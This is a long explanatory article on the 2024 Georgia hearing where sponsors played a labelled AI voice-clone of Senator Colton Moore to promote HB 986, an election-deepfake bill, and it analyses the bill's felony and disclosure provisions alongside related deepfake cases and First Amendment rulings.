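# The Colton Moore deepfake and Georgia's election-deepfake bill

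## The hearing of 18 March 2024 and the reaction

On 18 March 2024, Georgia state representatives Brad Thomas and Todd Jones played an AI-made recording to the state Senate's Judiciary Committee. In it, state senator Colton Moore and conservative activist Mallory Staples appeared to endorse a bill that Thomas and Jones were sponsoring. Moore and Staples were prominent opponents of the bill, and neither had consented to the recording. House Bill 986 (HB 986) would have made it a felony for campaigns and other political groups to publish certain deceptive AI-made media close to an election. The committee approved the bill the same day. Eight days later the full Senate tabled it, setting it aside without a vote on passage, and it never became law.

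A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning, one common method, uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in the same voice from a typed script. Politicians' voices are easy to clone because so much of their speech is public. Thomas cited a New Hampshire case to the committee, in which a political consultant was accused of robocalling voters before the state's presidential primary with a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that five states already had laws on election deepfakes when Thomas was promoting his bill. He hoped Georgia's would serve as a model for the country.

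The House had passed HB 986 by 148 votes to 22 on 22 February (Niesse, 2024), but the bill still needed Senate approval at the time of the hearing. According to the National Law Review's *Gold Dome Report*, four legislative days remained after the Monday of the hearing. Any bill that had not passed both chambers by 28 March would fail.

### The people involved

The dispute was among Republicans. LegiScan's record of the bill, *GA HB986* (2024), lists seven sponsors, all Republicans. Thomas, the lead sponsor, represented a district in Cherokee County, north of Atlanta. Jones, from South Forsyth, chaired the House technology committee. They had introduced HB 986 alongside a second AI bill, HB 988. A Georgia House of Representatives press release, *Reps. Brad Thomas and Todd Jones Introduce Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*, called HB 986 the "AI Transparency and Protection Act". Jones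 argued that voters have to know what a candidate believes, and cannot know it if someone else is using the candidate's name and likeness to deceive them.

Moore, from Trenton, was vice chair of the Georgia Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. He voted against most bills and was on poor terms with much of his party. Senate Republicans had expelled him from their caucus the previous fall, and the House had barred him from its floor the week before the hearing. Staples ran the state Freedom Caucus organisation. Both had campaigned aggressively against HB 986 on free-speech grounds.

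Three weeks before the hearing, on 26 February, Moore had attacked the bill with an AI-generated picture of his own, posted on X. It showed Nikki Haley, the former presidential candidate, riding a pink rhinoceros through a swamp, a pun on RINO ("Republican in name only"). In the post, Moore also called Thomas a RINO and accused him of trying to jail "patriots" for sharing memes like that one.

### The committee video

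Ross Williams covered the hearing for the Georgia Recorder, a nonprofit news site, in *Bill criminalizing AI use in deceptive election ads advanced by Georgia Senate* (2024). Moore was not in the room, but his voice came over the speakers while the screens showed his photograph and a notice that AI had created the voice. The Current republished the story under the same title (2024), with a photograph from the hearing that shows Moore and Staples side by side on a television above a similar notice. So the "video" of Moore and Staples was cloned speech over still pictures, which helps explain why some reports call it video and others call it audio.

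An image of Jones appeared on the screen first, with the line "I am an AI depiction of Todd Jones" and an offer to introduce an "AI generated friend Mallory", according to a report that week in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The fake Staples then greeted the senators as director of the state Freedom Caucus, said she had been "wrong about HB 986", and called the bill "vital to protecting the integrity of our elections" before introducing Moore.

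No outlet printed a full transcript of Moore's part, but the quotations in three reports overlap enough to give its likely order. The fake Moore opened by joking at the real one's expense that, thanks to AI, he was there to support a Republican bill, "proof that miracles do happen". On the free-speech objection, he asked how anyone could have a First Amendment right to use his voice and likeness in support of a policy he clearly disagreed with. He next announced a run for Congress in Georgia's 14th district, the seat that Marjorie Taylor Greene then held and the real Moore later sought. He then claimed that most Georgians regard the unwanted use of a person's characteristics as fraud, and that the law did not yet reflect this. He closed by warning the senators that the same technique could be used to fake statements by any of them, and asked whether they were ready for deepfakes to remain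 "a viable and legal campaign strategy".

Accounts of the congressional announcement differ. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the fake Moore declared his candidacy. In Williams's fuller quotation, the fake Moore made the announcement as a hypothetical, beginning with "What if I were to say" and ending by remarking that the clip was now out in the world for good. The second version is the better argument, because anyone who trimmed off the first few words would have had a clean recording of a sitting senator appearing to enter a race he had not entered.

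The rest of Moore's script would have made a poor forgery, because the character keeps admitting that the real Moore disagrees. Staples's lines were closer to the danger, because a short, serious statement in her voice that she had been wrong could circulate without its label and be believed.

Thomas told the committee that he and Jones had made the recording cheaply, with readily available software. Nover's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia*, published by the news site GZERO Media, quotes Thomas as saying that the version they used cost "like, $50", and reports his claim that a $1,000 version would fool even the mother of the person it copied. The second claim was Thomas's own estimate, and the committee heard no $1,000 version. The demonstration also couldn't show how many listeners a $50 clone would fool, because the screens told everyone in advance that the voices were fake.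 The senators could, however, judge how much the clone sounded like a colleague they heard speak regularly.

Thomas also told the committee that generative AI "surpasses the invention of the wheel", though it had "nefarious uses". At one point he cited the clone in support: "As AI Colton very well said", the bill would make it a crime to put out this type of media. Whoever wrote the script, the clone voiced the sponsors' opinion, which Moore himself rejected.

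### The vote, and conflicting accounts

The committee approved the bill with one vote against, from Steve Gooch, the majority leader of the Senate, where the bill next had to go to the floor. Sources agree on his dissent but differ on how many senators voted yes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's report from that week gives 9-1, Nover gives 8-1, and Williams wrote only that the bill passed nearly unanimously. LegiScan's history details the House floor vote but has no committee tally, so settling the count would require the committee's minutes or recording. Neither Williams nor The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported Gooch's reasons for voting no.

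It is hard to say how much the committee video affected the result. Williams wrote that the bill passed "thanks in part to the voice" of an absent senator, and an earlier hearing gives that reading some support. The ACLU of Georgia (2024), the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that the same committee heard a similar Senate bill, SB 392, on 29 January and tabled it after critics testified. Seven weeks later, after seeing the deepfake, the committee approved HB 986 almost without dissent. But SB 392 would have restricted social media users in general. The version of HB 986 that the committee approved was a substitute, a rewritten text that replaces the earlier one, and it applied to people affiliated with parties, candidates and political committees. HB 986 had also already passed the House by a wide margin. A narrower bill with that much support might well have passed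 the committee without the video.

The chamber and date of the hearing are better established, although one later account places it in the House. In a November 2025 column, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), Patricia Murphy wrote that Thomas and Jones had played their deepfake at a House hearing, and she called Moore, a senator, a state representative. Her own newspaper's report from March 2024 puts the screening in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Williams's story, dated 19 March, also names that committee and gives the day as Monday. The substitute bill, in the Georgia General Assembly's *Georgia House Bill HB986* (2024), carries the heading of the Senate Committee on Judiciary and a filing date of 19 March. HB 986 had been through a House committee earlier in the year, which may explain the column's error.

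LegiScan lists the committee's approval under 20 March, two days after the hearing, because of the legislative calendar. According to The National Law Review, the General Assembly met on Monday 18 March, set aside Tuesday for committee work, and returned to the floor on Wednesday the 20th, the first day the Senate could formally receive the committee's report.

### Reactions

Moore and Staples, whose voices Thomas and Jones had copied, are almost absent from the coverage. Neither Williams's story nor The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's report that week quotes either of them on the recording. Gaby Del Valle's article for the technology site The Verge, *State legislator makes deepfake of colleague to prove deepfakes are bad*, placed Moore's complaint about "patriots" and memes beside its account of the video. A reader could take the complaint for his reply, but Moore had posted it on 26 February,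 before the committee saw the video. Del Valle added that the Georgia Senate's press office had not immediately answered a request for comment.

Reporters mostly treated the stunt as clever and a little alarming. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution called the presentation "hauntingly creative and deeply chilling". The Guardian ran a story on 20 March, which Yahoo and AOL carried, and The Verge and Tech Times followed a day later. Del Valle and Nover credited the recording to Thomas alone, but the Atlanta paper named Jones as its co-maker both at the time and in the 2025 column. Del Valle was the bluntest about consent, with a subheading that read "No, it was not consensual", but her article defended the bill against Moore's description of it. She judged that the bill would probably not cover the Haley picture, because no reasonable viewer would take it for real.

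The episode is also in a database of AI harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Georgia Lawmakers Use Deepfake of Senator to Demonstrate AI Election Risks* (2024), classes the event as an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an "AI incident", in which harm has happened. The stated reason is that the coverage concerned a demonstration and a legislative response, and no election was harmed.

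That classification deserves little weight. AI generated the explanations in the entry, the page carries a warning against reading them as the OECD's official view, and the labels vary between articles. The Guardian's story is labelled a hazard on The Guardian's site and on AOL, but an incident on Yahoo, under the same headline. Del Valle's article is also labelled an incident, with the explanation that using Moore's likeness without permission violated his rights whatever the purpose. That explanation raises the question of whether copying a person's voice without consent is itself a harm. If it is, Thomas and Jones did some harm to Moore and Staples in order to warn against it. They did none if the harm lies in deceiving voters, because they labelled the recording and played it to legislators.

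### Other politicians' deepfakes

Politicians had used deepfakes to argue for regulation before. In September 2019, Fortune (2019) covered a bipartisan deepfake video involving Michael Waltz, a Republican congressman from Florida, and described it as the latest effort to regulate the technology. Jones similarly lent his own image to a cause he supported when he appeared at the start of the committee video. A deepfake of a volunteer shows that the technology works without giving anyone grounds to complain.

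The senators heard a colleague endorse what he was known to oppose. This was much closer to what a dishonest campaign would do than a sponsor imitating himself would have been. But Thomas and Jones used the voices of two people who had every reason to refuse, and gave them no say in the script.

The 2025 column describes the same technique in an actual campaign. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the US Senate, made a video from the official portrait of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. Speaking in an AI-generated copy of his voice, Ossoff seemed to dismiss the effect of the government shutdown on farmers and boast of voting to prolong it. This video also had a notice, but it was small, and viewers on a phone could see it only after opening the clip to full screen and clearing away a caption. Murphy's friend had called her to ask whether she had seen what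 Ossoff was saying. Thomas and Jones had both endorsed Collins.

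## What the bill would have made a crime

The substitute that the committee approved (LC 49 1918S) was the last version of HB 986 before the Senate tabled it. Its text, in the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 986*, would have created a new felony, fraudulent election interference. It would also have required disclosures in campaign advertisements that use AI, with fines for violations. The two measures differ in whom they cover and when they apply, so a video could violate one but not the other.

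### The elements of the felony

To convict someone of fraudulent election interference, a prosecutor would have had to prove that:

- the defendant was a "person" in the bill's narrow sense: someone employed by, on the staff of, or "similarly affiliated" with a candidate, a party or other political body, or any kind of political committee;
- the defendant published, broadcast, streamed or uploaded materially deceptive media, meaning audio, video or a still image that appears to show a real individual's speech or conduct that never occurred, and that a reasonable observer would think authentic;
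- the defendant knew it was false;
- the publication came within 90 days of an election;
- the defendant intended to deceive at least one elector (a voter); and
- the purpose was to significantly influence a candidate's chance of winning that election, to create confusion about its administration, or to influence the result of a referendum.

The substitute did not require that a fake be made with AI. An earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986*, which Thomas and Jones introduced in January 2024, covered only fakes made "through technological means" and left out human impersonators. Under the substitute, a campaign that hired a good impressionist to record a false confession could have committed the same felony as one that cloned the voice with software.

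The January version would also have punished anyone who "creates" a deepfake with the forbidden intent. Under the substitute, making one would not have been a crime until somebody published it. Intent to deceive one voter would have been enough, even if nobody fell for the fake. But a campaign worker who passed on a fake believing it was real would not have committed a crime.

HB 986's 90-day window would have applied to primaries, run-offs, special elections and recalls as well as general elections, because the bill borrowed its definition of "election" from the state's campaign-finance law, which Justia reproduces in an older edition of the code. Georgia's election code ordinarily leaves primaries out of the word, as William & Mary's *Georgia Election Code* shows. For a candidate in both the May 2024 primary and the November general election, the two windows together would have covered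 about half the year. The fake had to be aimed at the same election that opened the window, so a nearby city council run-off would not have made a video about a US Senate race a crime.

The referendum clause mistakenly refers to "such referendum" when no referendum has been mentioned before it. The January version had "an election or referendum" at this point, and the first half of the phrase seems to have been lost in the rewriting. A court would have had to decide what the remaining words meant.

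The definition of "person" limited the bill the most. A supporter with no post in any campaign, or a foreign government, could have uploaded a convincing fake the night before the vote without committing this felony. Williams reported that Thomas defended the limit at the hearing, arguing that lawmakers could "tightly prescribe" rules for political organisations, but that adding private entities and companies might create a First Amendment problem that he believed the bill did not have.

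### Solicitation, exemptions and enforcement

A second felony, solicitation, would have covered anyone in the same group who "commands, encourages, or requests" the offence. It would have applied to a campaign manager who told a junior employee to post a fake. It is less clear whether it covered requests to outside contractors, because the requested act had to be a violation, and only affiliated people could commit one. A campaign might have argued that its freelance video editor was not a "person" under the bill, though the obvious reply is that hiring the editor created the affiliation.

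The bill exempted anything the First Amendment protects, and named satire, parody, artistic works and journalism by "bona fide news organizations". Broadcasters, internet providers and online platforms were also exempt if their only connection to a campaign was selling it advertising.

Either felony would have carried a fine of up to $50,000 as well as a prison term of two to five years. The January version had set the minimum term at one year. The state attorney general and local prosecutors could both have brought cases, but only after the State Election Board had recommended prosecution to the attorney general. The board would also have had to publish the findings of every investigation it completed. Prosecutors could have brought a case in the county where the defendant or the affected candidate lived, where any part of the crime took place, or where someone received the media. The Senate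 committee added that last option, which could have allowed prosecution over an online video in almost any county in Georgia.

A prosecution would rarely finish before polling day, so the bill also provided for injunctions, which here meant court orders to stop distributing the media. The individual depicted, the attorney general, and any candidate whom the fake had injured or was likely to injure could ask a judge for one. The version that passed the House, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986*, had given the same right to organisations representing voters likely to be deceived, but the Senate committee removed those organisations.

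### The disclosure rule

Under the second measure, anyone could use AI-generated content in a campaign advertisement, "notwithstanding" the felony, if the advertisement gave four pieces of information:

- the candidates or committees that created, sponsored and paid for it;
- the name of each person it impersonated;
- that the events shown may not have happened; and
- that AI made some or all of the content.

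In a video, the notice had to be at least 30 percent of the picture's height and stay visible for at least 30 percent of the running time, or nine seconds of a 30-second advertisement. The text also had to contrast with its background and appear in every written language the advertisement used.

For comparison, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires the printed statement in a candidate's television advertisement to stay up for four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the picture height, or about 43 pixels. The House version of HB 986 applied its 30 percent requirement to the letters themselves. At 324 pixels tall, only three lines of a few characters each would fit on the screen, too few for a notice with several names. The Senate committee dropped the word "letters" so that the 30 percent could describe the whole block of text, which would have room for six lines of 54 pixels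 each.

An audio-only advertisement would have had to include a spoken notice at the same volume and speed as the rest of the ad. A 30-word notice takes 12 seconds to read at 150 words a minute, which is a large part of a short radio spot or robocall. Minor editing that would not substantially change a viewer's understanding would not have required a notice.

Breaking the disclosure rule would not have been a felony. Fines would have started at $10,000 per violation, and a campaign that used undisclosed AI media to ask for donations would have forfeited the money it raised within ten days of the appeal. The narrow definition of "person" applied only to the felony, so the disclosure rule seems to have also covered private individuals who made campaign advertisements. Its notice requirement had no 90-day limit. A later clause authorised the state's campaign-finance commission to investigate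 "within 90 days of an election", but it is unclear whether this limited the commission to violations in that period or allowed it to act even when a vote was close.

### The committee video and the Haley picture

Thomas and Jones played their fake of Moore and Staples 64 days before Georgia's primary of 21 May 2024, within the period the felony would have covered. But the fake met few of the felony's other conditions, because they had labelled it and wanted to win votes for a bill in committee, not to mislead voters about an election. The disclosure rule would not have applied either, because the fake was not a campaign advertisement.

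Posting only the clip of the fake Moore announcing that he is running for Congress, without the notice, could have been a felony. If a rival campaign's employee had done so before the primary to mislead voters about who was running, it would have been close to a textbook case of fraudulent election interference. An unaffiliated prankster who posted the same clip would not have committed the felony.

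Moore's AI picture of Haley on the pink rhinoceros does not meet the bill's definition of materially deceptive media because, as Del Valle said, no reasonable observer would think it authentic. It is also plainly satire, and there is no sign that Moore meant anyone to believe it. He did post it close to an election, on 26 February, when Haley was still running for president and Georgia's presidential primary was 15 days away.

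By the time Moore complained that the bill would jail people for such memes, the House had passed a version with the reasonable-observer test, the satire exemption and the narrow definition of "person", so the felony would not have applied to most people who post memes. His complaint fits the January version better, because that version covered everyone and had neither the test nor the exemption, though it still required an intent to deceive voters.

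### The Biden robocall

Thomas's own example, the New Hampshire robocall in Biden's voice, is harder to fit under the bill. Thousands of voters received it on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", though voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, had written the script. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)'s *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed it to an acquaintance on a Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording a little over an hour later, for $150. By the next evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer had told the company to display the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

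If Kramer had done this in Georgia with HB 986 in force, most of the elements would have been easy to prove. The recording was fake and he knew it, a primary was two days away, and the message was likely to confuse people about how voting worked. Thomas told the committee he was concerned about confusion over the administration of an election. Kramer would have disputed the intent. He testified at his trial that the calls were a warning about AI (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Thomas and Jones also made their video to warn about AI, but they labelled it, while Kramer's warning depended on voters believing the call.

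The remaining question is whether Kramer was a "person". He had done work for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden in the primaries. In an interview cited in the FCC's order, Kramer described a contract to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and said the campaign did not know about the robocall. Fortune (2024) also reported that he said he acted alone.

A prosecutor could have argued that the contract was enough, since the bill required an affiliation with a campaign but did not require the defendant to be acting on its behalf. The defence could have answered that a contractor hired to collect signatures in other states is not "similarly affiliated" to an employee or staff member, particularly if the job was over. Both readings are reasonable, and a court might well have chosen the narrower one because the law was criminal. On either reading, the felony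 would not have covered a consultant with no campaign client. It also would not have covered the man who made the recording, who had no campaign role and did not publish it. The January version would clearly have covered Kramer. Supporters were still using the robocall as their example when the House debated a successor bill in March 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads* (2025).

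The legal actions against Kramer relied mainly on older laws and had mixed results. In September 2024, the FCC fined him $6 million for the false caller ID rather than the cloned voice. It counted $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

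New Hampshire prosecuted him on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in New Hampshire. Ramer wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed", but nobody reported their reasons.

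HB 986 would have ruled out the defence about impersonation, because it covered fake speech by any "real individual", whether or not that individual was named or was a candidate. But it would have given Kramer a new defence that New Hampshire's prosecutors did not have to answer, which was that he was not a "person".

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, also sued Kramer, who never answered the complaint. A magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each voter in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). That was $500 under federal telephone law plus $2,000 under state election law, with the sum tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. The district judge accepted the recommendations, The Center Square reported. By December 2025, one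 of the plaintiffs' lawyers was referring to Kramer's "plan to defy the court's order" in Insurance Journal (2025).

None of these plaintiffs could have sought an injunction under the final text of HB 986. Voters were never on the list of those who could seek one, and the Senate committee had removed groups like the League from it.

### The Collins video of Ossoff

Mike Collins's campaign made the fake video of Jon Ossoff and posted it from its own account, so the people responsible were clearly "persons" under the bill. Ossoff never said the words in the video, and the campaign had an obvious interest in voters thinking less of him.

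It is less clear whether a reasonable observer would have believed the deepfake. Murphy, writing in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, thought the picture looked real enough but found the script so exaggerated that she was not sure viewers could tell whether it was real. In one line, the fake Ossoff says he has "only seen a farm on Instagram". The campaign could have called the deepfake parody and pointed to its label as evidence that it did not intend to deceive anyone. But the label is weak evidence of intent because phone users had to uncover it, and Murphy's friend had believed the words were Ossoff's.

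The video appeared too early to be a felony under HB 986, so a court would not have needed to consider these other questions. Murphy's column was last updated on 12 November 2025, more than six months before Georgia's primary on 19 May 2026 and almost a year before the general election on 3 November. The bill's felony window was 90 days, so for the primary it would have opened only on 18 February. Murphy described the sponsors' legislation as banning AI videos 60 days before an election, a shorter window that would also have excluded the video, but HB 986 allowed labelled advertisements even within its 90 days.

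The disclosure rule, by contrast, seems to have applied all year. The campaign's notice was small enough for phone users to miss, far short of the required 30 percent of the picture height, so the campaign would have faced a fine of at least $10,000. Collins might have objected that federal rules govern advertising in a US Senate race. If he had lost that argument, the campaign could have kept its script and cloned voice by making the notice much bigger.

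Murphy quoted Jones on the need for a law, but in her column neither he nor Thomas criticizes the video. Both had endorsed Collins. A Collins spokesman said the campaign would be "at the forefront" of such tactics.

### Consent and deception

The fake Moore says that using his characteristics "against my will" is fraud, which is a complaint about consent. But the word "consent" does not appear in HB 986. The felony it proposed would have protected voters from deception.

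Deceiving voters and using someone's voice without permission are different wrongs, and either can occur without the other. If a retired governor let a campaign clone his voice for a recording of a private phone call that never took place, he would have no complaint, but the campaign would commit the felony if it passed the recording off as genuine to win votes. If a campaign cloned Moore's voice without permission but attached a full notice, Moore would have good reason to be angry, but the bill would allow it. The disclosure rule required the notice to name "each person who is being impersonated", so the drafters expected campaigns to impersonate people lawfully.

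The New Hampshire court order required consent instead. One part of the injunction that the magistrate judge recommended bars Kramer from making automated election calls with a recording manipulated to misrepresent what someone said, "without that person's prior express consent". Under that wording, a label might not have been enough.

Thomas's remark that the bill would make "this type of media" a crime was therefore true only of unlabelled media meant to fool voters, and the committee video did not fit that description. HB 986 would have let a person shown in a deepfake ask for an injunction, but only against someone who was violating the felony section. If a campaign had used a clone of Moore's voice to endorse his opponent, with a notice of the right size, Moore would have needed another law to stop it.

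## Fraud or protected speech

Thomas and Jones's case for HB 986 rested on four claims:

- cheap software can make anyone appear to say anything;
- such fakes mislead enough voters to matter;
- existing law does not deal with them; and
- the First Amendment permits a felony limited to deliberate deception.

Thomas put the last claim most bluntly. Before the House vote in February 2024, he said that "fraud is not protected speech", according to Capitol Beat. After the bill failed, he made the same point in WABE's *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*, saying, "The simple fact is fraud is fraud." Most opponents attacked this claim, but the other three also needed evidence.

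### How convincing the fakes are

The committee video could not show whether anyone would mistake the clone for Moore, because Thomas and Jones had labelled it. To find out, they would have had to play the senators a mix of unlabelled real and cloned clips and ask which were real. Even then, the result might not have applied to voters, who know Moore's voice less well and are not listening for a fake.

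A parody of Kamala Harris is better evidence, because it reached people who had no warning that it was parody. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", made a mock campaign advertisement with an AI copy of her voice. The imitated Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire", according to his lawyers' account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. Users retweeted it more than 240,000 times, according to the appeals court ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

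Kohls and other satirists sued California over its own deepfake law, AB 2839. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that ordinary people had mistaken the satirists' videos for authentic ones, though he did not say how many. This suggests that a cloned voice fools some listeners even when the script is absurd. California's lawyers had argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. But all three voters who sued over the Biden robocall had recognised it as fake.

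### Whether they mislead enough voters to matter

California's expert witness told the court that political deepfakes had spread widely online and could affect whether people vote, how they vote, and whether they trust the result. The judge accepted this and found that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. But his summary does not estimate how many votes deepfakes have changed, and evidence that they can influence voters does not show that they often do.

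The experts disagreed about whether corrections work. California's witness called deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to Grok, the platform's chatbot, as remedies already in wide use. The judge sided with the plaintiffs without finding that corrections work, because California had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail and had not done so.

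Minnesota's attorney general filed two expert declarations on the same question, both concluding that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. Professor Jeff Hancock's declaration cited a journal article that did not exist. He had used ChatGPT, which generated the false reference, and the judge struck out the declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). His conclusion may still be right despite the false citation.

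The number of responses is known in an older case, which involved fake advertisements rather than deepfakes. Just before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey posted or reposted three images on Twitter that falsely suggested Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number shown, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). Similar images were already circulating, so Mackey's posts did not necessarily prompt all of the texts. About 98 percent of the senders received an automatic reply saying that the advertisement had nothing to do with the Clinton campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting. The false claim was easier to correct than a deepfake video would be, because the campaign had spotted the images early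 and the company controlling the number could reach everyone who used it, while there is no such list of people who believed a video.

The Harris video also shows that labels can be removed, which is their main weakness. People who saw the video through Musk's post did not see Kohls's label. HB 986 would have put the notice in the picture itself, where it is harder to lose than in a caption. But the notice would not have had to stay on screen for the whole video, so anyone could have cut a clip without it.

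### Whether existing law is enough

In 2025 Staples campaigned against SB 9, the bill that revived HB 986, with a newsletter headed *We Need to Kill Gavin Newsom's Bill in the Senate*. She argued that anyone misrepresented by a fake can already sue for defamation, so there was no need to "criminalize speech". The California judge took a similar view and also cited privacy and copyright claims as existing remedies.

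These remedies work best for a person whose reputation has suffered. They are less suited to the committee video, since a fake endorsement of a bill may embarrass a senator without defaming him. They also do little for deceived voters, and a lawsuit can take years, so it may not be resolved until long after the election.

Staples cited Mackey as a warning of how prosecutors use laws like this. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote, and the trial judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025, after the session in which Staples campaigned, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal.

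The reason was lack of evidence. The federal statute applies only when two or more people conspire, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey had joined a plan. Mackey belonged to a private Twitter group called the War Room, whose members had discussed fake voting instructions. But only 12 of the group's messages concerned the scheme, the group received more than 600 messages a day, and he had posted nothing there in the two weeks before his tweets. He testified that he had found the images on 4chan, a public message board. The court assumed, without deciding, that the statute could cover a scheme of this kind.

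Mackey's case supports both sides. He faced prison for posting memes, as Staples said, and a jury convicted him on evidence that the appeals court found inadequate. But the court noted that posting the images alone would not have violated the statute, even if he had meant to stop people from voting. Thomas wanted to close that sort of gap, but HB 986 would have closed little of it, because its felony did not cover people with no campaign or party affiliation.

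Existing law applied to the man behind the Biden robocall, but mostly because of the false caller ID, and a jury acquitted him of the election charges. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no agreement among the states, which leaves campaigns with rules written for other problems. So Thomas and Jones were right that there was a gap in the law, although the law protected the person depicted better than it protected voters.

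### "Fraud is fraud"

Thomas used "fraud" in its everyday sense. He told WABE that "a lot of people feel like that's fraud" when someone makes a video of a person doing things they never did. In law, fraud usually also requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and HB 986 required neither.

The difference matters because of *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. The court struck down the law that made his lie a crime and rejected the idea that a statement loses First Amendment protection just because it is false. When the state compared AB 2839 to a fraud law, the California judge relied on *Alvarez* and answered that fraud requires reliance or actual injury, and that an intention to "deceive and manipulate" was not enough.

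A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in August 2026 about a Minnesota law on false voting information, which is separate from the state's deepfake law. The voting-information law banned knowingly false statements made within 60 days of an election and intended to stop someone voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to argue that felons who had left prison but were still serving their sentences could not vote, although a state statute said they could. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) wrote for the court that the law did not work like a fraud statute, because it applied even if no listener acted on the statement. The court ordered a preliminary injunction in the group's favour.

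*Alvarez* protected a man's lie about winning a medal, though that lie was as easy to check as whether Moore said the words in a recording. This weakens one reply that supporters of HB 986 could make, that the Alliance was offering an opinion about a disputed point of law while a deepfake of Moore misstates a fact. A better reply is that a state can regulate protected speech if the law passes strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored means. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Stras read that remark as allowing such bans only when they otherwise satisfy the First Amendment.

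During the House debate, Jones asked, "Don't we want truth in advertising?" Commercial advertising is a poor comparison because courts allow much more regulation of claims about products than of claims about politics.

### Memes and censorship

The Current reported that Thomas told the committee that people who post memes had nothing to fear. That was true of most of them, but Moore, as a Republican senator, was probably affiliated with a party or campaign in the bill's sense. The picture of Haley was plainly satire, but a realistic cloned voice would be harder to defend, because viewers do mistake satire for the real thing.

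Mary Franson, a Republican state representative in Minnesota, was closer to the situation Moore feared. She shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video, and the appeals court found that Minnesota's deepfake law arguably prohibited her doing so. HB 986 required more proof than Minnesota's law, because prosecutors would have had to show that she knew the video was fake and intended it to deceive.

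Rep. Charlice Byrd, a Republican from Woodstock, objected to HB 986 on principle. In the House debate, she compared it to the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and said, "In the process of providing security, you abolish liberty." Neither Capitol Beat nor Niesse quotes her giving an example of legitimate speech that the bill would have punished.

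William Quinn, a conservative writer and podcast host, was more specific at the March hearing. He said that European countries had criminalised certain kinds of speech, and that once a government starts doing this, "almost any type of speech is open to interpretation". He also doubted that government could legislate "thought, intent, or the outcome of certain actions". Courts judge intent in most criminal trials, so that objection would apply to most criminal laws. His worry about interpretation is more serious. When the judge in California asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that had started the lawsuit, the lawyer took no position.

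Staples objected to the word "affiliated", which she thought could cover party volunteers and even activists who come to the Capitol to argue about bills. She also distrusted the requirement that the State Election Board recommend a prosecution, since control of the board could pass to Democrats. But her comparison with California understated how severe Georgia's bill was. California's AB 2839 relied on civil lawsuits, while Georgia's HB 986 carried at least two years in prison. By the time she wrote, SB 9 had reduced a first offence to a misdemeanour.

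### The ACLU's objections

The ACLU of Georgia had raised its objections in January 2024, when Sarah Hunt-Blackwell, its First Amendment policy advocate, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the companion bill, SB 392. WABE later described this as testimony on HB 986. In *Prepared Remarks*, Hunt-Blackwell (2024) asked for clear disclaimers on deepfakes, exemptions for news media, social media companies and satire, and civil remedies in place of felony charges.

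The final text of HB 986 largely met the first two requests through its disclosure rule and exemptions. It only partly met the third, because it allowed injunctions but kept the felony.

Arguing against the felony, she told senators that Minnesota and California did not criminalise deepfake offences, but Minnesota had done so in May 2023.

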